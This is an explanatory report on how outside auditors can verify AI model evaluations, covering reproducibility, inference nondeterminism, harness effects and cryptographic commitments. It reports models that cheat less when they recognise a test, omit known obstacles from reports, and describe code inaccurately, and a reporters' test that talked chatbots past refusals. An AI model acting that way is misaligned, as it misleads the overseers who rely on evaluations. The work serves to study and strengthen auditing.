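Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and had told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the system card that OpenAI published on November 17. According to its summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles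 when reporting on their work, which is the failure that the missing-file audit tests for.

Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible for the good scores. The omitted obstacles are harder to dismiss as a misleading test result, since a model acting to impress the examiners would presumably have mentioned them.

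Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way because the model recognised tests so often, Transformer reports. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

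In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

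Suppose a model hides missing files 34% of the time in ordinary use but only 7% of the time when it recognises a test. If the auditor's tasks are convincing, twenty clean answers favour the reliable model over this one by about 1,460 to 1. If the model recognises the tasks as tests, the ratio is (0.95 / 0.93)^20, or about 1.5. The twenty answers may look the same in both cases, because the model can suspect a test without writing that it does. An auditor who wrongly thinks the tasks are convincing will therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence as much as a reader who trusts the auditor.

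peralice also came close to misreading the transcripts. The automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's own descriptions of its solutions looked so honest that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. On closer inspection the grader was right, and the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had described.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation changed the success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose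 changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

This may explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since peralice's line described the task as a benchmark of behaviour, not just as a benchmark. In the missing-file audit, a model may report the missing spreadsheet at once if it takes the task for a test of honesty, but may invent the figures if it takes the task for a test of summary writing, because it assumes the examiner forgot to attach the file.

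## Running the audit again

An outsider who doubts a transcript can sometimes audit the model themselves instead of relying on someone else's report. In the earlier example, a 5% chance that the transcript was staged limited its reader to a likelihood ratio of 20, however many clean answers it contained. A reader who runs twenty new missing-file tasks and sees twenty admissions gets the full ratio of 376,000, because they saw that nobody leaked the tasks or dropped a run.

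Repeats also help people who run nothing themselves. Suppose three teams report clean results, and a reader gives each team a 5% chance of having staged them. If the three doubts are independent, the ceilings multiply, and the ratio can reach 20^3 = 8,000. But the teams may share a fault. If there is a 1% chance that the provider drilled the model on a list of questions that all three used, the ratio cannot exceed

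1 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05^3) ≈ 99

and no number of extra teams using that list can raise it above 100. Teams that write their own questions can.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers use "repeat", "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Here, repeating an audit means running the same questions again with the same set-up. Reproducing it means that somebody else uses the auditor's materials, such as the questions, code and log, to try to reach the same result. Replicating it means testing the same claim with new questions.

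| | What stays the same | What agreement supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Everything the auditor controls | The result was not a fluke of random sampling | A mistake in the questions or the grading |
| Reproducing | The materials, but not the people | The auditor described the work correctly, and the score follows from it | Questions that the provider has drilled, or that cover too little |
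| Replicating | Only the claim | The claim holds beyond one list of questions | A narrow weakness that the new questions never touch |

The easiest way for an outsider to reproduce an audit is to grade the logged answers again and recalculate the score, without running the model. This catches careless grading and bad arithmetic, but the outsider still has to trust that the log is genuine and complete.

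A claim that the model *can* fail may be true even if a repeat audit doesn't reproduce the failure. If a model invents sales figures in 1% of tasks, an outsider who runs twenty tasks has only an 18% chance of seeing it happen. A claim about how often the model fails should hold up in a large enough repeat. A claim about missing files in general needs replication with other kinds of files and jobs.

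### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Random sampling soon makes two runs of the same prompt diverge. Many interfaces let the user turn it off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable next piece of text. In theory, the same prompt then produces the same answer every time.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates one at a time). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and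 eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

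A provider's server processes requests from many users together, in batches. The size of a batch affects how the chips divide up the sums, and adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output then follows from a different word. An auditor can't see or control how many other people are using the server.

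Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers. Many people had blamed differences in answers on chips finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but the calculations in question don't depend on that order. The researchers rewrote three kinds of operation so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fix slows the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers built the method into SGLang, a program that many people use to run open models.

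Rounding can also affect scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) changed the batch size and the number and type of chips, again with random sampling off. The accuracy of one small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, varied by up to 9% because early rounding differences led to different reasoning.

### Rates can hold when transcripts don't

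In the Feynman experiment, no wording made up more than 7.8% of the answers, so the chance that two runs match word for word is at most 7.8%. But two runs agree on "Queens" or "New York City" about 98% of the time. Somebody who repeats the experiment will therefore conclude that it failed if they compare whole texts and that it succeeded if they count birthplaces.

Suppose an auditor runs 300 tasks in which a file is missing, and the model reports the missing file in 285 of them, or 95%. An outsider who runs the same 300 tasks may get no identical replies, but if nothing has changed, the outsider's count should usually fall between about 275 and 295.

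That range is wider than the auditor's range for the true rate, about 92% to 97%, because the repeat has its own sampling error. A repeat of the same size falls outside the auditor's range about one time in six, even when both teams did everything right. Small repeats are much less informative. If the model's true rate of admitting the problem is 95%, an outsider who runs twenty tasks has about an 8% chance of seeing three or more in which it doesn't, for an observed rate of 85% or lower.

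### The dispute over election answers

A repeat score well outside the expected range suggests a cause other than chance, and with a commercial model there are many possible causes. The provider may have updated the model without changing its name. It may have changed the system prompt, the instructions that it places before the user's text and usually doesn't show. The model may have gained or lost a tool, such as web search. The AI grader may also have changed, and a more lenient one raises the score even if the model is the same. The auditor can detect this by running the new grader on the old log.

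A dispute before the US midterm elections concerned such differences. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from a consulting firm's test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's error rate was one in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

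Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable because an API customer and a visitor to the website can get the same model with different instructions and tools. Voters mostly use the website, so a claim about voters needs evidence from there. IFPG's comparison is the right response, but its strength depends on the number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% errors on the API to 20% on the website, a tester needs about 170 questions on each. Detecting a fall to 30% takes about 3,000. With fifty questions on each, the two rates could differ by 18 points through chance alone, so a "comparable" result would be weak evidence that the API and the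 website have similar error rates.

Outsiders can no longer run the comparison as they could have in October. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on the website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on October 17 that Claude was due to start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month. If IFPG collected some answers before that change and others after it, its October figure mixes two versions of the product.

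NPR reporters also ran their own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but after the reporters said they were in a hurry and tried two or three prompts, four gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative persona. OpenAI called this unrepresentative of how most voters use ChatGPT. It has a point about frequency, and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. But the reporters showed that the refusals could fail, even if such requests are rare.

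Other teams have asked different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default consumer models of six developers with 15 ordinary voter questions and, for each state, five adversarial questions about disputed claims. The questions, the chatbots and the months all differed, so the gap between 36% and 13.9% isn't a failed replication. The broad claim that chatbots often get election facts wrong has replicated, but no particular error rate has.

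### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize foundation runs the test with two kinds of harness, which is the software that passes information between the game and the model. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

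OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table also gives the scores of two earlier OpenAI models.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8%, or 13.3% in OpenAI's own run | 38.3% in OpenAI's own run |
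| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, reports that OpenAI found the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

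The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

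Both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are correct, but they support different claims. The 100% shows that the model can finish the games when it keeps its earlier reasoning, which is how a customer would sensibly use it. The 70.3% is better for comparing models under one set of rules. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's results table lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but with the Standard harness Fable leads 79% to 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). An outsider who reruns the test without knowing which harness produced the published score could get a result 30 points different and wrongly suspect fraud.

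### When a repeat fails

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied what scientists need to repeat each other's work by following British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. The ones that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who changed jobs. Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people can't fully write down and may not know they have.

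Tacit knowledge makes a failed replication hard to interpret. Collins's best-known example, in *Changing Order* (1985), is the physicist Joseph Weber's claim, around 1970, to have detected gravitational waves with a large metal bar. Other teams built detectors and found nothing. Either their detectors were bad, or the waves were weaker than Weber reported and his detector was bad. Physicists had to know the right result to tell which detectors were good, but they needed a good detector to find the right result. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

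One way out is calibration, or testing the instrument on a signal of known strength. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses into the bars and showed that their method of analysis detected them better than his. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, and Collins concluded that calibration could not settle the matter by logic alone. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists had good reasons for their verdict. For instance, Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings were about four hours apart, because the two laboratories used different time zones. Franklin's argument is stronger, because the regress is real if the only evidence is whether the results agree, but investigators can usually check the equipment, the analysis and the clocks separately.

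When an auditor reports that a model hides missing files in long jobs and a second team finds nothing, the original finding may be wrong, or the second team may have built folders so artificial that the model recognised a test. Suppose a skilled team would find a real weakness 90% of the time and a clumsy one 20% of the time, and neither would find one that doesn't exist. If the skilled team finds nothing, that result favours "no weakness" by 1 / 0.1, or 10 to 1. If the clumsy team finds nothing, the ratio is only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 to 1. An outsider who can't tell which kind of team repeated the audit, and thinks each is equally likely, gets 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2 to 1.

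Calibration would help here too. Someone outside both teams could prepare a model to hide missing files in jobs of more than 600 steps, then see whether the second team notices. Weber's objection still partly applies, because a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

Some of an auditor's skill is easy to write down once somebody has noticed it. In NPR's experiment, a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have reported that no chatbot recommends candidates, but the remark about being in a hurry fits on one line of a protocol. Outsiders can copy an automated auditor's program, instructions and settings exactly, which makes the regress less serious for models than for lasers. But the study with the benchmark transcripts found that the background material given to an automated auditor can change its scores enormously, so the copy has to include that material. Outsiders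 also can't learn from the program why its designers thought certain scenarios were worth trying.

### The debate over evaluation science

Researchers disagree about how much to prioritise repeatability. Thinking Machines Lab calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" and treats varying answers as an engineering fault to fix. Wallach, Desai and colleagues, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), are more concerned with what a test measures. They want evaluators to define a concept precisely before scoring it, as social scientists must with ideas such as democracy. A perfectly repeatable test of "honesty" may really measure how often a model apologises. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for tests that track performance in real use, measures that improve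 over time, and institutions that maintain them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) emphasize access more. They want audit procedures to be automated, transparent and reproducible where feasible. But they argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone withheld bad results, and that meaningful assurance requires independent experts with access to non-public material.

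These positions are compatible in principle, but an auditor with a fixed number of runs has to choose between them. Three hundred runs of one spreadsheet task give a precise rate for that task, while ten runs of each of thirty tasks give a rougher rate for each one but a far better idea of how the model handles missing files in general. The second audit is more useful to most outsiders, and word-for-word repeatability adds little to it. Such repeatability matters more when someone wants to prove which model wrote a text.

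### What outsiders cannot rerun

The access that Brundage and colleagues recommend makes an audit deeper but harder to repeat. An auditor may see an unreleased model, its internal workings or a version without safeguards, none of which the public can use. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Repeating an audit can also be expensive, even with a public model. ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness cost $26,098.

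Models also go out of date or become unavailable. ISD's September report covers GPT-5.5, but OpenAI was already publishing results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can check a finding about it. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can keep a copy and run it years later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a changing system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

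Some findings are too dangerous to repeat in public. If an auditor discovers a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, publishing the prompt would let outsiders confirm the finding, but it would also let attackers use the prompt. The auditor can show it to the provider and a government agency, but everyone else has to rely on their reports.

Even harmless questions become less useful after publication, because later models may train on them. Suppose that in 80% of new tasks, a model admits that a file is missing, but it has learned the right answer to every published task. If half of an outsider's 300 tasks come from the published list, the model will score 90%. Scoring the published and new tasks separately would reveal the gap. ARC Prize protects its test by scoring models on unpublished games, and offers other games that anyone can play. Outsiders can therefore replicate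 its results on the public games but can't repeat the official run. If an auditor keeps the questions secret, readers also can't tell whether the auditor chose them before or after seeing the answers.

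## Commitments and public randomness

An auditor can keep questions secret until an audit is over and still prove afterwards that they were written before the answers. To do this, the auditor first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the text of the questions without revealing it.

### Fixing a text in advance

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short string. A common one, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can calculate these strings quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Suppose the auditor publishes the fingerprint of twenty missing-file tasks on Monday, questions the model on Tuesday and publishes the tasks on Wednesday. Readers can then hash the tasks and compare the result with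 Monday's string.

A hash alone doesn't hide a text that somebody can guess. If the provider knows that a task comes from a list of 1,000, it can hash all 1,000 and look for the match. The auditor therefore adds a salt, a long random string, before hashing, and reveals it along with the text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it leaks nothing about the text, and binding, meaning that nobody can open it to two different texts. A provider can also commit to its model, so that customers can later detect whether it has switched to another. It should commit before it sees the audit questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them first.

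Monday's fingerprint shows that the auditor had fixed the tasks by then, but not that the auditor kept them from the provider. Ruling out a leak requires tasks that depend on something neither party could have known.

### A log that exposes deletions

A tamper-evident log links its entries by using each fingerprint to calculate the next. In a toy version with three runs, an admission counts as 1, a silence counts as 2, and the chain starts at 5. For each run, the auditor multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the run's result, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

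| Run | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1, admission | 7 × 5 + 1 = 36 | 36 |
| 2, silence | 7 × 36 + 2 = 254 | 52 |
| 3, admission | 7 × 52 + 1 = 365 | 62 |

The auditor publishes the chain's final value, 62. If the auditor later deletes the silent run, the chain ends in 51, and if the auditor changes the silence to an admission, it ends in 55. With numbers this small, a dishonest auditor could easily find another log that ends in 62. A real log uses a function like SHA-256 and includes the whole transcript in each entry.

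The chain exposes a change only if someone else already has a copy of a later fingerprint. Otherwise, the auditor could delete run 2, recalculate the rest and publish 51 as if it were the original. Posting the latest fingerprint after every run prevents this. The chain also can't reveal a run that the auditor never entered. The auditor therefore has to commit to the number of runs beforehand, and readers should count any missing run as a failure.

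The same kind of public log can hold the rules of an audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes that a funding agency publish hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt template in such a log, so that any later change to them would be detectable.

### The Fiat–Shamir method

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to replace the verifier's coin flips with a hash of what the prover has said so far. In the three-colouring proof, for example, the prover locks the colours in boxes, and the hash names a line in place of the verifier. Google's proof about its quantum circuits used this method.

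1. The prover shuffles the colours for all 3,000 rounds and makes a salted commitment to the colour of every point in every round. These commitments are the locked boxes.
2. The prover hashes the graph and all the commitments together.
3. A public formula turns the hash into a list of 3,000 lines, one for each round.
4. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of each listed line.

Any reader can recalculate the hash, work out which lines it selects and check that the colours differ. The prover cannot know which lines will be selected until the commitments are final, and changing a single commitment changes the whole list of lines. If each round had its own hash, a forger could redo the failed rounds one at a time, as the rival reporter did by cutting scenes.

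The drawback of this method is that a forger can make repeated attempts in private. In a conversation, a cheating prover gets one attempt, with less than a 1 in 10^13 chance of success. With a hash, the forger can change one salt and try again, and at a billion tries a second would succeed in about three and a half hours on average. The remedy is to use more rounds, since about 8,800 reduce the chance per try to roughly 1 in 10^38.

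The verifier's random choices must also be safe to reveal. Once the boxes are locked, the prover gains nothing from seeing which line the verifier has picked. But in the protocol for showing that two graphs differ, the prover has to identify the result of the verifier's private coin flip, and replacing that flip with a public hash would reveal the answer.

*On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* (Pass, 2003) explains why readers can forward such proofs to others. When a zero-knowledge proof uses a public random string, the standard definition lets the simulator choose the string. In the colouring example, the simulator could decide which line to open in each round, lock two different colours at its ends, and then announce a "public" string that names those lines. A real forger has to use the string that everyone already has, so cannot produce the record. Pass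 therefore calls a protocol deniable only if the verifier could run the simulator itself. A single-message proof that relies on a public string fails this test because its recipient can forward it.

A public hash function doesn't make every exchange transferable, though. Pass also constructs a two-message protocol that uses a hash function and remains deniable. He notes that other cryptographers have found schemes that are secure with an ideal random function but insecure when any actual hash function replaces it.

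### Questions from a bulletin board

Questions can also come from a public source during the conversation. Dodis and colleagues imagine a wiki that gives every post a time stamp and an unpredictable identifier. The receiver posts each of the sender's messages on arrival and uses the new post's identifier to generate the reply. Nobody can make the wiki replace an identifier it has already issued, so its contents prove the exchange took place.

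In the missing-file audit, the auditor could post each answer and use the last three digits of the identifier to choose the next of 1,000 tasks. If the digits are 417, the model gets task 417. Readers can then see that nobody knew which task came next until the previous answer was public. A hash of the conversation would be less safe, because a provider could keep adding spaces to an answer or rewording it until the hash gave an easy task.

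This exchange proves less than the one Dodis and colleagues describe, in which only the real sender could have produced the messages. Anyone can type "The file is missing" in reply to task 417. Readers also have to trust whoever runs the wiki not to choose the identifiers.

### Searching for a lucky seed

Programs that make random choices usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices. An auditor who publishes the seed lets readers recreate the tasks, but they can't see how many other seeds the auditor tried.

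Take a test of ten tasks and a model that bluffs half the time. The model passes with a probability of 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. If somebody tries 1,024 seeds, the chance that at least one gives a pass is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 0.63

With 5,000 seeds, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%. The searcher can abandon each seed at the first silence, so finding a pass takes about 2,046 tasks on average, or less than three hours at five seconds a task. Readers who check the winning seed will find that it produces those ten tasks.

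In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds for them without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), and this troubled cryptographers for decades. Anyone could hash the seeds and confirm that they led to the curves, but some people suspected the agency of trying seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. In October, Anthropic's researchers discovered that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number program started with the current time. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) reports that the seed of the widely used curve P-256 was the 1,842nd in its sequence. The feared attack relied on 70 bits of freedom, or a choice among about 10^21 seeds. Valsorda calculates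 that even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, it would have had barely 30 bits, or about a billion choices.

A billion choices were too few to rig the curves, but rigging an audit takes far fewer. An auditor who can choose among 32 plausible dates and 32 ways of ordering the task list has 1,024 combinations, or ten bits of freedom. At least one combination is then likely to produce a pass, even if each has only a one-in-1,024 chance.

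Public randomness removes the choice. A randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. NIST runs one and lists audits among its uses. In an audit, the beacon is meant to stop auditors from biasing the selection or being accused of it, and to stop those under audit from knowing the selection in advance. According to NIST, each output contains 512 random bits, a time stamp, a signature and a hash link to earlier outputs. Each output also commits to the next one, so NIST knows each value slightly before everyone else. Another beacon, drand, is run by a network whose members jointly produce a value every three seconds, and nobody can predict the values unless enough members collude.

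The auditor first commits to the whole plan and names a *future* beacon value as the seed. The plan then has only one seed, so the bad model's chance stays at 1 in 1,024. The plan must be unambiguous. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) points out that public randomness makes a process auditable only together with an exact procedure for using it.

An auditor could still register many plans and mention only the one that happened to give the desired result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) analyses this problem for an organisation that holds 1,000 private items and must reveal a random tenth of them. If ten items are bad, a single sample misses them all with probability 0.35. If the organisation secretly draws five samples, the chance that at least one misses them all is 0.88. Secret draws also weaken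 penalties. If one item is bad, a single sample finds it 10% of the time, so a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating is enough to deter a purely self-interested cheat. With five secret draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

Karamuk and colleagues solve this by having the parties agree on a name for the audit beforehand. Several independent servers each accept only one commitment under that name and sign a timestamped receipt for it. After the draw, anyone relying on the audit checks what every server registered. The auditor can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a network fault, because a registered audit without a complete published record counts as failed. The scheme works if at least one of the required servers is honest.

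### Adaptive questions from a public program

Both Fiat–Shamir and the beacon work only if a public rule derives the questions from public randomness. A human auditor chooses the next question by private judgement, so readers can't tell whether it came from a hunch or was arranged with the provider beforehand.

A public rule can still be adaptive. In the search that halved the range of job lengths, the next question depends on the answers so far, and anyone who has those answers can work it out.

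An automated auditor can do the same with questions in ordinary language. If its weights, instructions, software and seed are public, a reader can feed it the logged answers and confirm that it produces the logged questions. The reader doesn't need to run the tested model, which can stay private and may respond differently every time. But the auditor has to produce exactly the same words on every run given the same answers, so it needs downloadable weights and software like Thinking Machines Lab's.

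Current audits only partly meet these conditions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses Petri with Anthropic's closed model Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, so outsiders can't make this check. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) uses the open-weight GLM 5.2 as the auditor but the closed Opus 4.8 as the judge. Readers could in principle check the questions, and they could grade the answers themselves. Petri also normally lets the auditor roll a conversation back and try another approach, so a complete log has to include the abandoned branches. The first study turned this feature off. The commitment must also cover the auditor's background reading, because it changed the scores substantially in the experiments by Slater and colleagues.

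Removing human judgement can mean missing useful evidence. A person may notice that a model wrote "the available data" where it usually names the spreadsheet, and ask a follow-up question that no programmer thought of. One compromise is to let people explore in private first, then commit to a program that tests for any pattern they found and run it on new tasks selected using a public randomness beacon. The exploration then needs no proof, because the public run supplies the evidence.

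Publishing the auditor's code also helps the provider, which can run the code against its own model as often as it likes and train until the model passes. A new seed changes the tasks but not their style, and if the program can write only 2,000 different tasks, the provider can train the model on all of them. Adaptive rules also leave cases untested. A model that passes every step of the halving search is tested at only ten job lengths, from 500, 750 and 875 up to 999. If the provider trains it to report missing files at those lengths, it will pass however it behaves at the other 990. Shifting each length by a random amount from the beacon would prevent this.

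If the provider knows the seed at the start of a conversation, it can work out which answers lead to easy follow-up questions. Using a fresh beacon value at every turn removes that advantage. The auditor can also commit to the code and keep it secret until the audit ends, but this protects only one audit, and readers have to trust that nobody leaked the code.

### A protocol for the missing-file audit

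Suppose the claim is that a model reports the missing file in more than 85% of the tasks a certain program can generate. The audit has 300 tasks, and the model passes if it reports the missing file in at least 275.

1. The provider publishes fingerprints of the model, its standing instructions and its tools.
2. The auditor writes a plan containing the claim, the program that builds each folder and removes a file, the automated auditor with all its background material, the grading rules, the number of tasks and the pass mark. The plan also names a beacon and says which of its values to use, starting at noon the next day.
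3. The auditor adds a salt, hashes the plan and registers the fingerprint with three independent servers under an agreed name.
4. At noon the auditor hashes the beacon's new value together with the plan's fingerprint. The result is the seed for the first task. Later beacon values supply the seeds for any follow-up questions.
5. Within two minutes the auditor enters the whole exchange in a chained log and posts the latest fingerprint. The next beacon value then gives the seed for the next task.
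6. Runs that crash or finish late stay in the log and count as silences.
7. After the last task, the auditor publishes the plan, the salt and the full log.

An outsider can hash the plan, query the servers for what they registered under the name, and recreate each task from the beacon values. Rerunning the automated auditor on the logged answers confirms that it produces the same follow-up questions, and recalculating the chain confirms that nobody altered the log after posting. Suppose the log shows 283 admissions, 14 silences and 3 crashes. The model passes because it has at least 275 admissions. A model that admits the problem 85% of the time would pass only about once in 2,600 audits, while one that admits it 95% of the time would pass more than 99% of them.

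The gain for outsiders depends on what they doubted. Suppose an outsider's 5% doubt was 3% about rehearsed questions and discarded series, and 2% about invented or hand-picked answers. If the protocol removes the 3%, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 50.

Regrading 300 transcripts takes effort, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the provider can do most of such work without being trusted. If auditors want to catch errors a tenth as large in a claimed rate, the provider has to score about 100 times as many answers, but the auditors recheck only about ten times as many. The method tolerates some disagreement over grading, as long as the smallest error the auditors want to catch is more than twice the average disagreement. For an error of five percentage points, the two sides must disagree on fewer than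 2.5% of answers. The paper assumes that the provider doesn't change the model once the tasks are drawn.

Even if every check succeeds, the protocol does not prove that:

- the named model wrote the answers, which requires evidence from the provider or its hardware;
- the auditor logged the first answer to each task rather than the best of several;
- the provider had never seen the task program;
- nobody ran other audits under other names and kept quiet about them;
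- the tasks resemble what users ask for, or the model took them for real work;
- the grading rules count the right answers as admissions;
- customers will get the same model next week.

The protocol also relies on digital signatures, which the recent discoveries in cryptography may affect. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive American systems to replace older methods at once. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Karamuk and colleagues' servers sign their receipts with Ed25519, which uses such a curve. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that these curves are weak, because the agency already preferred larger keys in its earlier guidance and the public wording is inconclusive.

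Anyone who could forge the servers' signatures could backdate a commitment to before the draw. drand's signatures use a different kind of elliptic curve, and anyone who worked out drand's secret key could calculate its future random values. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, so an auditor starting now should ask for receipts signed under those. Publishing the fingerprint in several newspapers would also help, because the copies would show that it existed by the publication date without relying on any signature.

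## Proving which model gave the answers

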